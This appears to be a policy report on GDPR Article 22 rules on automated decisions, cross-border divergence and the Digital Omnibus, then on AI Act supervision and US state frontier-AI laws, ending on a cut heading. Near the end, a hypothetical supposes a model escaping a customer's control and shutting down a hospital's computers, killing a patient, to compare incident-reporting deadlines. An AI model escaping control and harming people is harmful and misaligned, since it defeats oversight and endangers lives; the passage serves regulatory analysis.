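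Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars* describes the new rules as aligned with the EU's in substance. That is fair for the safeguards but understates the main change, which is that a British lender no longer needs a contract, consent or an authorising law to automate loan refusals when it uses no sensitive data. It can rely on almost any ordinary ground for processing data, including its own legitimate interests. For sensitive data, the law still requires explicit consent or a legal basis in the public interest. Article 22C sets no deadlines of its own, unlike the section 14 procedure it replaced.

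A bank that moved from Dublin to London could gain from the more permissive British rules only for some of its customers. If it continued to lend to people in Madrid, the EU's GDPR would still apply, because it covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. The bank would also lose the one-stop shop and might have to deal with several national authorities separately. While the bank makes decisions about its British customers in Dublin, EU law also applies to those decisions. If it moved that part of its business to London, only the British rules would apply.

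Customers or workers could lose rights if a company moved control of their data to another country. The British drivers who sued in Amsterdam relied on EU law because Uber and Ola controlled their data from the Netherlands. If a platform now moved control of British drivers' data to a London company, those drivers might no longer be able to use Article 22. The platform might not have to move any offices or staff. After Brexit, Google and Facebook both transferred their British users from an Irish company to an American one by changing their terms. They did so years before the 2025 reform, so they were not responding to Articles 22A to 22D, but the transfers show how easily a company can change which law applies.

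Companies can also keep sending personal data from the EU to the UK without extra safeguards. In December 2025 the Commission renewed its decision that British law protects personal data adequately, and the renewal runs until December 2031. The British parliament had already passed the reform, so the Commission knew about the new rules on automated decisions. It can suspend or withdraw its decision if British protection weakens further, which gives the British government a reason not to define "meaningful" human involvement too loosely.

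Ten months is too short to tell whether activity has moved. Lenders do not have to announce that they have automated refusals or moved their scoring teams, and ordinary trade statistics do not cover such decisions. Privacy notices could provide evidence, because they must name the controller. If several companies replaced an Irish or Dutch controller with a British one for their British customers during 2026, that would suggest arbitrage, especially if they stopped using human reviewers at the same time. If lenders automated more decisions in Britain without moving anything, that would be a direct effect of the looser law rather than arbitrage.

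## Whether the differences made the law unclear and costly

Lawyers disagree about many points in Article 22, but most of their disputes concern wording that is the same in every member state, so they are weak evidence that national additions cause confusion. The additions do create one problem, because the GDPR has no general rule on which country's additions apply when a company in one country makes a decision about a person in another.

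### Whose additions apply to a cross-border loan

Under Article 4 of the 1995 directive, a company followed the law of the member state where it had the establishment whose activities involved the processing. The GDPR's drafters left this rule out, presumably because they expected a single regulation to make it unnecessary, yet they kept opening clauses that let member states add their own rules. They dealt with conflicts between national laws only for journalism and other forms of expression, where, under recital 153, the law of the controller's member state should apply. Member states therefore wrote their own rules on when their additions apply, and these rules overlap.

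Suppose a lender in Frankfurt with no office abroad offers loans online to people in France. A woman in Lyon applies, and the lender's software refuses her because of a credit score.

Under section 1(4), the German data protection act applies to private companies that process personal data in Germany or through a German establishment. The lender does both, so it can rely on section 37a, Germany's new exception for credit scores, if it meets the conditions.

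The French data protection act covers the case too. Under Article 3, the whole act applies to companies established in France, and the rules that France adopted under the GDPR's opening clauses also apply whenever the person lives in France, even if the company is established elsewhere. Those rules presumably include Article 47, which lets private companies automate decisions only on the basis of contract or consent. Its other exception covers administrative decisions, not loans. So French law prohibits the lender's automated refusal, although German law permits it.

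The wording of the GDPR slightly favours the lender. Article 22(2)(b) requires authorisation by a law "to which the controller is subject", and the lender is subject to German law. The article lets states permit automated decisions, but it does not expressly let them forbid what another state has permitted. France could argue that the clause in its own law makes the lender subject to French law as well, and that the German parliament should not decide how lenders treat people in Lyon. The CJEU does not appear to have ruled on the point.

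The result may depend on where the woman brings her case. The GDPR lets her sue where the lender is established or where she lives. A German court would start from section 1(4) of the German act, and a French court from Article 3 of the French one. If she complained to the French authority instead of suing, the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule would make the authority in Hesse the lead, and German officials would have to decide whether to enforce a French statute.

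If the countries are reversed and a lender in Paris refuses a man in Berlin, French law applies because the lender is established in France. The German act applies only if the lender processes data in Germany, which is doubtful when its staff and servers are all in France. The man in Berlin might then have no right under section 37a to learn how reliable his score is, even though the woman in Lyon would have that right if the Frankfurt lender relied on the section.

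A lender can avoid most of this trouble by relying on the contract exception, which both countries recognise. It would owe the woman in Lyon the three protections in Article 22(3). It would also owe her the disclosure that Article 47 requires of companies, but this disclosure adds little now that the CJEU requires an explanation of each decision. The Consumer Credit Directive also gives applicants in both countries much the same right to human review. The conflict matters mainly for a lender that needs section 37a because it cannot show that automation is necessary for the contract. Even so, a cautious lender will pay a lawyer to work this out, an expense it would not have if the GDPR had kept a rule on applicable law.

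### Disagreements over "solely" and "significantly"

*Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR* (2022) is the fullest review of how authorities and courts applied Article 22 before the CJEU first ruled on it. Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna wrote it for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank in Washington. They collected more than 70 cases from 18 countries in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and the European Data Protection Supervisor. Nineteen were court rulings, and the rest were decisions, opinions and guidance from data protection authorities.

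A collection like this can show what people disagreed about but not how often, because authorities do not publish every decision and uncontroversial systems rarely reach a court. It is also now partly out of date, since the CJEU and several national courts have ruled on the same questions.

To judge whether a decision was "solely" automated, authorities tended to consider more than whether an employee had confirmed the result. They also looked at reporting lines, staff training and whether internal rules set out when staff should depart from the software's proposal. The Article 29 Working Party had recommended broadly this approach, but authorities could still reach different conclusions about the same system.

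The clearest example was the Austrian employment service, whose software estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work and sorted them into three groups, which affected the support they could expect. An adviser made the final decision. In August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority prohibited the system, partly because it feared that busy advisers would just adopt the software's result. That December the Federal Administrative Court overturned the prohibition, giving more weight to the advisers' final say and their instructions to question the result. Both bodies applied the same article to the same facts in the same country, so differences between national laws could not explain why they disagreed.

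Courts and regulators were similarly split over what counts as a significant effect. In March 2021 the district court in Amsterdam held that Uber's system for matching drivers with passengers did not affect drivers significantly enough to fall under Article 22. That month it also held that Ola's automatic deductions from drivers' pay did. Three months later the Italian authority treated the software that distributed work among Foodinho's riders as covered. Uber's and Foodinho's systems were different, but both influenced how much people earned, and a delivery company reading those two decisions in the summer of 2021 could not have been sure which approach its own authority would take.

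Later rulings removed some of this uncertainty:

- After the CJEU held in the SCHUFA case that a score can itself be a decision, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court set aside the ruling on the employment service. The lower court had to examine how strongly the advisers relied on the software.
- The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed with the district court in April 2023 and held that the automated allocation of trips did significantly affect Uber's drivers.
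- The CJEU's 2025 judgment in the Austrian credit case established what a company must explain once Article 22 applies.

It is still unclear how much reliance on a score is too much, or how long a suspension must last before it significantly affects a driver. Uber's appeal against its Dutch fine may help answer the second question. This uncertainty burdens companies, which have to guess and may guess wrong. But a single European statute with the same wording would have caused the same disputes, and courts, not legislators, have resolved the ones settled so far.

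### Different lists of systems that need an impact assessment

National differences had a more direct effect on impact assessments. The GDPR requires one for any systematic and extensive evaluation of people that leads to automated decisions with serious effects. Each data protection authority must also publish a list of other processing that needs an assessment, and the lists differ.

Ireland always requires an assessment when an organisation uses profiling or "algorithmic means" to decide who gets access to a service, even if the software is only one element in the decision. Hungary lists credit rating as a separate category. Spain and Poland instead list criteria, such as profiling or automated decision-making, and normally require an assessment if a system meets at least two.

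Most credit scoring needs an assessment everywhere, because a lender that scores applicants and refuses them automatically meets two criteria and probably falls under the GDPR's own rule as well. The differences between the lists matter more for simple systems. A company might, for example, automatically refuse a phone contract to anyone whose stated income is below a fixed limit, without profiling anybody. Under the Irish list, the company needs an assessment. Under the Spanish or Polish list, the system might meet only one criterion, and the company could decide that it doesn't need one.

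The EU may soon remove this difference. One European list would replace the current 27, according to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a note for national officials. The change is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that the Commission proposed in November 2025 to simplify several EU laws on data, with a separate proposal for the AI Act. The Board would also have to publish a list of processing that needs no assessment. Publishing such a list is now optional for authorities.

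The institutions disagree on who should decide the final content of the lists. The Commission wanted the European Data Protection Board to draft them, but wanted the power to revise and adopt them itself. The governments preferred to leave the lists to the Board. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a draft from February, would give the Board nine months to produce the lists and require it to review them at least every three years. National lists would stay valid in the meantime.

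This is probably the easiest case for a single rule. The lists deal with a technical question, no country has a constitutional tradition at stake, and companies gain something even if the common list is as strict as the Irish one. The drawback is that an authority that spots a new risk would have to persuade the Board to list it, instead of adding it to its own list.

### What the Commission's evaluations found

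The Commission has evaluated the GDPR twice, in June 2020 and July 2024. In the first evaluation, when every member state except Slovenia had adapted its law, the Commission concluded that states' extensive use of optional opening clauses had caused a degree of fragmentation, which made cross-border business harder. Its main example was the age at which children can consent to online services, and it suggested considering a common age. This difference is easy to understand and measure, because a company either needs a parent's consent for a 14-year-old or doesn't.

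By 2024 the Commission was hearing at least as much about how regulators applied the GDPR as about national statutes. Businesses complained that authorities interpreted the same provisions differently. For instance, authorities in different countries disagreed about the legal basis for processing patients' data in clinical trials. Some national guidance also conflicted with the European Data Protection Board's. The Commission asked the authorities to bring their guidance into line.

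Both evaluations support the view that companies get different answers in different countries. They are weaker evidence that the opening clause in Article 22 is the cause, because they do not isolate the effects of national rules on automated decisions. They also rely heavily on reports from companies, authorities and other interested groups. Companies have good reason to report every legal difference that bothers them, without necessarily working out which ones cost them money.

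### Separating the cost of divergence from the cost of the rule

Figures on the cost of data protection law are common, but few show the cost of differences between national laws. When the Commission proposed the GDPR in 2012, it expected a single law to save businesses about €2.3 billion a year in administrative costs. That forecast was about replacing 27 national laws on all of data protection. It does not show how much the remaining differences cost after 2018, or how much of that cost comes from Article 22.

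The newest figure comes from slides for national officials, in which the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025) put the expected administrative savings for businesses at €5 billion by 2029. Much of this would come from relaxing or merging duties that already apply throughout the EU, such as reporting the same security incident under several laws, so that part would be just as large if all member states had identical statutes.

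Suppose, using invented figures, that a lender operating in five countries spends €200,000 on staff who review refusals and on software that explains them. It also spends €10,000 per country on legal advice about national additions, which brings its total to €250,000. Under one European rule, it would need the advice only once and would pay €210,000. The national differences therefore cost it €40,000, or 16% of the total, and reporting the whole €250,000 as the cost of fragmentation would overstate that cost about sixfold. Real figures could be much higher or lower.

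Researchers could replace the invented numbers with real ones by asking lenders of similar size what they spend on automated decisions, then comparing those that serve one country with those that serve five or ten. They would also need to subtract costs that come from language, credit records and consumer law. No such comparison seems to exist for Article 22, and there is no well-documented case of a company dropping an automated service in one member state because of that state's safeguards.

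The Commission did not fill the gap when it proposed to amend the article. In its June note, the Council's presidency acknowledges that the package had no impact assessment and that many governments considered this a problem. Germany was among those that wanted an assessment. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the governments' common position in October, as Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* ("More AI training, less data protection").

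### How the Digital Omnibus would change Article 22

The Commission's text of November 2025 would have replaced the article's "right not to be subject" to automated decisions with a statement that such decisions are allowed "only where" one of the three exceptions applies. It would also have widened the contract exception, letting a company rely on it even if the decision "could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means".

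The first change was partly a matter of presentation. A rule that allows something "only where" certain conditions are met prohibits it otherwise, so companies would still have needed an exception. But the article would no longer have described the protection as a person's right, and such wording can influence how judges approach doubtful cases.

The second change would have had more practical effect. The Article 29 Working Party's strict test of necessity, read literally, could remove almost all of the exception for loans, because a bank employee can always look at an application. The Commission's supporters can fairly say that nobody knows how slow or expensive human review has to be before software becomes necessary. Applicants who want an answer the same day may also prefer the software.

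The draft preamble kept a weaker test, under which a company choosing among equally effective automated methods should use the less intrusive one. The company would no longer have to consider whether a person should decide instead. The applicant would still have the three protections in Article 22(3), but only after being refused.

#### From the article to the preamble

The governments first rejected the change. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the digital rights network EDRi welcomed the fact that the Council's February text had dropped several amendments to "core structural elements" of the GDPR, including the one to Article 22.

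In April the presidency brought it back in a weaker form, at the request of several governments. The Council of the EU's explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes the compromise. Article 22 would keep the right not to be subject to automated decisions and the present wording of the three exceptions. The clarification about contracts would move to recital 38 in the preamble, which would explain that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if software is not the only way to make it.

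The Council of the EU's draft negotiating mandate of 22 June, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), kept that explanation in the recital. The governments took another four months, until 21 October, to agree on the whole package, and by then attention had moved to other subjects. White's summary of their position covers the definition of personal data, AI training, cookies and incident reports, but does not mention Article 22.

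Moving the sentence to the preamble disappointed people who wanted a clearer law. In June, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complained that the Council's version "trims the statute, fattens the recitals" and gives more power to regulators whose strict interpretations had made reform necessary. The criticism fits the treatment of Article 22 well, because a company that reads only the article would still find the word that caused the trouble, "necessary".

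A recital can still have considerable influence. The CJEU based its minimum safeguards for national laws under Article 22 largely on recital 71, which is not binding either. A court could use the new recital 38 in the same way to allow automatic loan refusals under the contract exception, or it could give the recital little weight. Companies would not know which until a case reached the court.

#### What the change would mean for national laws

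Neither the Commission's text nor the April compromise changed Article 22(2)(b). Each member state could still authorise automated decisions and choose safeguards above the CJEU's minimum. The presidency's June list of more than fifteen simplification measures also has no rule on applicable law. After the reform, the woman in Lyon and the lender in Frankfurt would still face the question of which law applies.

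A wider contract exception could still make the question less important. If lenders could almost always automate a refusal because it concerns a contract, they would no longer need a national law that permits this. Companies would have something close to a single EU-wide permission, even if no parliament repealed its statute. But national conditions, such as Germany's limits on the data used in credit scores, would lose much of their effect. Almost nothing would change for public authorities, because they rarely decide about benefits or taxes under a contract.

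#### Requests for an explanation

Another amendment could affect applicants who want to know why they were rejected. The Commission proposed letting companies refuse a request for access to personal data, or charge for it, if the person was abusing the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". A request for an explanation from an applicant who is thinking of suing the lender might have counted as abuse, even though the CJEU recognised the right to an explanation so that people could contest decisions.

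The governments' February draft narrowed this ground by requiring the company to demonstrate an abusive intention, for example that the person had offered to withdraw the request in return for some benefit. The June draft added requests made "with the intention to adversely affect a judicial procedure". A court would probably not apply this to someone honestly looking for evidence, since that hardly harms a procedure. But a company could use the phrase to delay its answer, and the person would then need to complain or sue before learning anything.

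### Governments that disagree about clarity

All of the governments said they wanted legal certainty, but they disagreed about how to achieve it. One disagreement was over the definition of personal data, which determines whether the GDPR applies. In written comments collected in the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), Austria welcomed the decision to leave the definition alone, while Sweden wanted to continue work on an updated one. The existing definition has 30 years of case law, which reassures those who know it. A new definition might be easier to read, but it would lead to new litigation.

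By June, Denmark doubted that the simplification effort was still worthwhile. It found no single change unacceptable, but warned in the Council of the EU's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text (P2B, GDPR, e-privacy/cookies, cyber)* (2026) that together the changes meant "there is not much simplification left". The presidency responded with its list of measures and argued that more ambitious amendments could create legal uncertainty without clearly simplifying anything.

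The dispute over Article 22 shows that both sides have a point. The Commission's wording would have made it clearer to lenders what they may do, but by giving them more freedom. The present wording protects applicants better if authorities read it strictly, which is not certain. People who ask for "clarity" often also want a particular answer, and their proposals would be easier to judge if they said so.

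### One set of guidance instead of many

To reduce differences between national authorities, the April compromise would also have directed them to refrain from adopting guidelines on matters that the European Data Protection Board has already addressed. This responded to the complaint in the Commission's 2024 evaluation. A lender active in ten countries would have read one document on automated decisions, and no authority could have later published a different view of the same question.

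Requiring national authorities to stay silent on every matter the Board's guidance covers has obvious attractions, but companies would then depend on the Board to update that guidance promptly. The Board's guidance on automated decisions predates the CJEU's judgments on credit scores. Guidance for 27 countries also takes time to negotiate and tends to leave out local detail.

The German authorities' interpretation of section 37a would have been a difficult case. It explains a German statute, which the Board has no reason to discuss, but does so by interpreting Article 22, which the Board's guidance covers at length. A sensible version of the rule would let authorities explain their own country's additions and stop them only from contradicting the Board on the common text. The phrase "matters already addressed" is too vague to make that distinction, so a proposal meant to reduce uncertainty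 could start a new dispute about which subjects authorities may still address.

Some form of the proposal remained in June, when the presidency's list of measures included more guidelines from the Board and "a more consistent application of data protection authorities' interpretation". The proposal would not make the Board's guidelines legally binding. Authorities could still reach different decisions in individual cases, and the Board could settle those differences only through its existing procedures. Critics who already think regulators have too much power over the meaning of the GDPR would see the proposal as replacing many interpreters with one powerful one, which would be more predictable but harder to correct if it is wrong.

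### The negotiations in Parliament

The European Parliament has not yet adopted its position. Its civil liberties and industry committees share the file, and Marina Kaljurand and Aura Salla are in charge of the report. Their joint draft of June 2026 largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions proposed in an earlier civil liberties draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). MediaLaws' *Digital omnibus legislative tracker* lists a vote scheduled for 10 November on the internal market committee's own opinion on the package.

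Agreement may be difficult. In early October, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) described the camps in Parliament as still far apart. Rudl expects Parliament's position in February 2027, and Parliament, the Council and the Commission can negotiate a final text only after that. EU leaders had asked for all the pending simplification packages by the end of 2026, so this one will miss their deadline. Until the package passes, a lender that automates refusals has to work with the present article, the CJEU's judgments and any national additions that apply to the lender.

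## What the record implies for AI safety rules across jurisdictions

Anyone writing AI safety rules for several jurisdictions must, like the GDPR's drafters, define what triggers the rules, decide how far local law may depart from them, and choose a regulator for cross-border cases. The GDPR's drafters did not specify which country's additions apply or require anyone to measure the results. The EU's AI Act and the newest American state laws handle these questions differently. Some of these laws also cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, where a mistake could do far more damage than a wrongly refused loan.

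### How the AI Act divides supervision

The AI Act is a regulation, so it binds companies directly. Its duties apply to every company that puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is established (Article 2, as set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

National authorities supervise most AI systems, much as product inspectors supervise toys or machinery. The European Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, through its AI Office. Companies that provide these models have had duties since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A Commission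 regulation specifies how its experts get access to a model, which can include access to the source code. The regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), extended the AI Office's supervision to AI systems whose maker, or another company in the same group, built the underlying general-purpose model, and to AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. It is already law, unlike the companion package that would amend Article 22 of the GDPR. The Office therefore supervises a chatbot that runs on its maker's own model, while a national authority supervises a recruitment tool that a small firm builds on another company's model. Some sensitive systems, including those for critical infrastructure and the courts, stay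 with national authorities even if they fall into one of these categories.

The omnibus also postponed the duties for high-risk systems. For uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, it moved to 2 August 2028. The preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and the "delayed establishment of national competent authorities". The right to an explanation in Article 86 depends on the same high-risk classification, so it will presumably apply to few systems before those dates.

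Member states had until 2 August 2025 to appoint those authorities. Spain had already created a dedicated agency in 2023, Ireland divided the work among more than a dozen existing bodies, and Germany missed the deadline. The states had the same rules this time, but some were less ready than others to enforce them, and the EU responded with a delay for all of them. According to the Council of the European Union's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Commission proposed the omnibus in November 2025 and Parliament voted on it in June 2026. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline for high-risk systems.

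### Common definitions and triggers

The disputes over "solely" in Article 22 suggest that a rule should apply whenever software has a real influence on a decision. They also suggest that every jurisdiction should use the same test, but two American states are about to try different ones.

Suppose a company recruits in Los Angeles and Denver. Its software scores each applicant from 0 to 100. A recruiter reads the files of everyone above 70 and glances at the others before rejecting them.

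California's privacy agency has written rules on automated decisions whose main duties begin on 1 January 2027. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A company that scores job applicants falls outside the rules if its recruiter understands the score, considers it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to decide differently. If the rules do apply, the company must tell applicants in advance that it will use the technology and explain on request how it did so. It must also let them opt out, with exceptions, including one for companies that offer an appeal to a human reviewer.

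Colorado's new law takes effect on the same day. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that it applies when automated tools "materially influence" an important decision about a person. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* quotes the law's definition of the technology, which includes scores and rankings that "guide, or assist" a decision. The rejected applicant in Denver almost certainly has rights under this law. Whether the applicant in Los Angeles has any rights depends on how carefully the recruiter looked at her file, and she cannot know that.

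Colorado's test is better for applicants, and it resembles the one the EU chose for platform workers. But the case for common definitions depends on lawmakers recognising a good definition when they adopt it. The best objection is that Article 22 already had a common trigger. The word "solely" applied in all 27 member states, so they all shared its weakness, and some of the wider protection came from national laws such as the French duty to explain. The word "materially" could also cause many disputes. If a score moves an applicant from twelfth place to ninth and the company interviews ten people, the influence is obvious, but much less so if the company interviews twenty.

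States can agree on definitions without a higher authority. New York's law on frontier models originally used thresholds based on computing costs. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a change to annual revenue of $500 million, which matched California's law and created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", as quoted in the National Law Review. This is easier for developers. But New York agreed to the change in December 2025, before California's law had taken effect, so it was not a result of policy experimentation.

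### A floor or a ceiling

Since the SCHUFA judgment, Article 22 has worked as a floor, a common minimum that national laws authorising automated decisions may exceed. The AI Act is mostly a ceiling, because it generally prevents member states from adding their own restrictions on AI systems, though they may give workers more protection and set stricter limits on some uses of biometric identification.

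Supporters of floors can point out that the CJEU's minimum put pressure on the weakest national laws and left the stronger French and Finnish rules alone. This is a good general model only if the minimum is high enough to matter and the additional local rules are worth their cost. Companies can fairly object that they pay for every additional rule, while hardly any government has learned anything from the variety. But companies have no good figures for those costs, so the European record does not support a ceiling either.

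In the United States this argument is about preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law.

#### Where federal preemption stands

Congress has not passed a law that preempts state AI rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists what the federal government has tried instead. In December 2025 an executive order told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband funds. In March 2026 the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which a federal regulatory scheme would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict.

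The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to override state law. It is clearly right about the president, since an executive order binds federal agencies and not state legislatures. The FTC has a slightly stronger case, because a valid federal regulation can override a conflicting state law, but a policy statement is not a regulation.

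Federal pressure can change state law even without legal force. Colorado passed the first broad American law on high-risk AI in 2024. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued over it, and Holland & Knight (2026) describe months of legal and political pressure before the legislature replaced the law in May 2026. The new law drops the duty to take reasonable care and the annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. It keeps duties on transparency, disclosure and record-keeping, which the state attorney general can enforce with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The xAI lawsuit could still delay the new law.

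Colorado abandoned its 2024 law before it took effect, so nobody will find out whether the duty of care would have reduced discrimination or what it would have cost.

Two members of the House of Representatives, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, have led the effort to write a federal statute. Their June draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would also have created federal duties concerning transparency, incident reports and whistleblowers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

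In July they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. States could still regulate the companies that use AI, so the Californian and Colorado rules on automated decisions would probably survive. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the existing frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets, despite the word "new" in the bill.

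The bill went to committee on 23 July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records no progress since. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January. Trahan has changed position and now wants "floor preemption", which would leave more protective state laws in place. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, does not expect this to end the patchwork of state laws.

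#### The arguments for and against

Mitchell's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* quotes Obernolte, who wants "a clear federal framework" that also promotes innovation. A single rule would save developers from filing the same information several times. The federal government also has intelligence agencies and national laboratories that no state can match. Perhaps the best argument concerns democracy. A developer trains one model for the whole country, so when California regulates that training, it also decides for people in Ohio, who cannot vote in California.

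Opponents fear a weak federal rule that no state could improve. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project complained that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The quality of a federal ceiling would depend on Congress keeping it up to date, and Congress has tried for decades to pass a general privacy law without success. A time limit like the three years in the June draft would help, because Congress would have to act again to keep blocking state rules.

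The European record supports neither side, so the remaining disagreement is about who should decide and how easy it is to correct a bad rule. On those grounds, federal law should displace state law only on subjects where federal duties are already in force. The FRONTIER Act comes fairly close to this, whereas the executive order targets state laws without replacing them.

### Whose law applies

The woman in Lyon and the lender in Frankfurt had no clear way to know which country's safeguards applied to her loan. A law that allows local additions should therefore also specify which ones apply. This requires each decision to have a location that everyone can identify, as loans do, because a lender knows where its applicant lives.

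Any rule for deciding which state's law applies has a drawback. If the law of the company's home state applies, companies have a reason to move to a lenient state. If the law of the affected person's state applies, a company must learn the law of every state where it has customers. The second rule seems better for loans and jobs, because companies decide which markets to enter, while applicants have no say in where a company is based.

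Neither rule works well for a frontier model that people everywhere use at once. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act covers models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, as quoted by IRMI. A developer in San Francisco must therefore follow both California's and New York's rules, and moving to Texas would not free it from either state's rules unless it also gave up its customers in that state. This makes relocating to avoid regulation nearly pointless, but it leaves developers with duplicate duties.

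New York can reduce duplicate reporting without giving up its power to enforce. *Section 1422 Reporting* (New York State Legislature, 2026) lets the state designate a federal reporting rule that is equivalent to its own or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rule and send New York copies of its reports. A developer that does so violates New York law if it violates the federal rule.

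California has a similar provision, but neither state's version covers reports that a developer files in the other state or in the EU. The provisions are also of little use so far because there is no federal reporting statute to designate. The two states could easily write a mutual version, since their laws are so alike.

### Who leads enforcement

The Uber case took about six years from the first French complaint to a decision on automatic deactivations. This suggests that one authority should lead cases that affect many jurisdictions, but that the others need a remedy if the lead authority is slow. This inference holds only if the delay came at least partly from how oversight is structured, and not just from a shortage of investigators.

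The AI Act partly provides such a remedy. A national authority that suspects a violation by a company under the AI Office's supervision can ask the Office to act. The Office must reply within four months, saying either that it will use its powers or why it will not. But the deadline covers only this first reply, and any investigation that follows has no time limit. If the Office declines, the national authority cannot open its own case under the act, because the Office's competence is exclusive.

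When it investigates, the Office can enter and seal business premises, make a company's commitments legally binding, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that refuses to cooperate. The omnibus also requires that the Office receive adequate resources, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the funding is not guaranteed.

The new laws improve on the GDPR's funding arrangement, under which one country pays for investigations that affect many. The AI Office draws on the EU budget and can recover its enforcement costs from companies that break the rules. The New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act, requires large developers to share the cost of running the supervisory office.

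A single lead authority may also lack staff, come under political pressure, or misjudge a case, and then nobody else can step in. The FRONTIER Act offers a sensible solution. Federal officials would set the rules and receive the incident reports, but state attorneys general could opt in to get the reports too and could sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Companies would have one set of duties and several possible enforcers. The EU has no equivalent for general-purpose models.

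New York has prepared for its own AI law, the RAISE Act, more punctually than many EU governments did for theirs. Its financial regulator has opened registration for large developers, and on 17 November 2026 the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

### Duties to measure and review

Nobody can say which national safeguard works best, because nobody measured their results. This suggests that new laws should require measurement from the start. Measurement is useful only if the events being measured are common enough to count, every jurisdiction counts them the same way, and lawmakers read the results.

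Hiring and lending decisions easily meet the first condition. California and Colorado offer a natural comparison because their rules start on the same day but have different triggers. Researchers could follow applicants to the same employers in both states and record how many asked for an explanation or a review and how many decisions changed. They would also need figures from before the rules start, which leaves less than a month to collect them.

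California will also require companies to submit information about their risk assessments to its privacy agency, starting in 2028. Colorado, by contrast, has dropped annual impact assessments. Its choice reflects the usual objection that such documents cost money and tend to become a formality. A company can write 80 pages every year without finding out whether its software is wrong. That problem justifies asking for a few numbers instead, such as the share of challenged decisions that a reviewer reversed, but it doesn't justify dropping the reporting requirement entirely.

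### One serious incident under three sets of rules

California and the EU already require frontier developers to report serious incidents, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. The EU's duty comes from Article 55 of the AI Act, which sets no exact deadline. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, specifies the details for the companies that signed it.

| | EU | California | New York |
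|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | General-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Above 10²⁶ training operations | Above 10²⁶ training operations |
| Who receives the report? | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| By when? | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened |
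| Imminent danger to life | No separate deadline | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Suppose a large developer in San Francisco, which has signed the EU code, learns at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027 that its model has escaped a customer's control and shut down the computers of a hospital in Lyon, and that a patient has died. The developer must report to New York by 9 a.m. on Thursday. It must send the AI Office a first report on the death by 11 March, or by 3 March if the attack has irreversibly disrupted the hospital. Its report to California is due by 16 March. If the model is still running and threatens other patients, the developer must warn a suitable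 authority by Tuesday morning. The American duties apply wherever the victim was, so the developer must report a death in France to two American states.

A company of this size could write three reports without much difficulty, but the same people would also be trying to stop the model. They would have to track three deadlines, each counted from a slightly different moment, and three definitions of a reportable event. A common form and a common first deadline would help them without weakening any jurisdiction's rules.

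#### A theft without a victim

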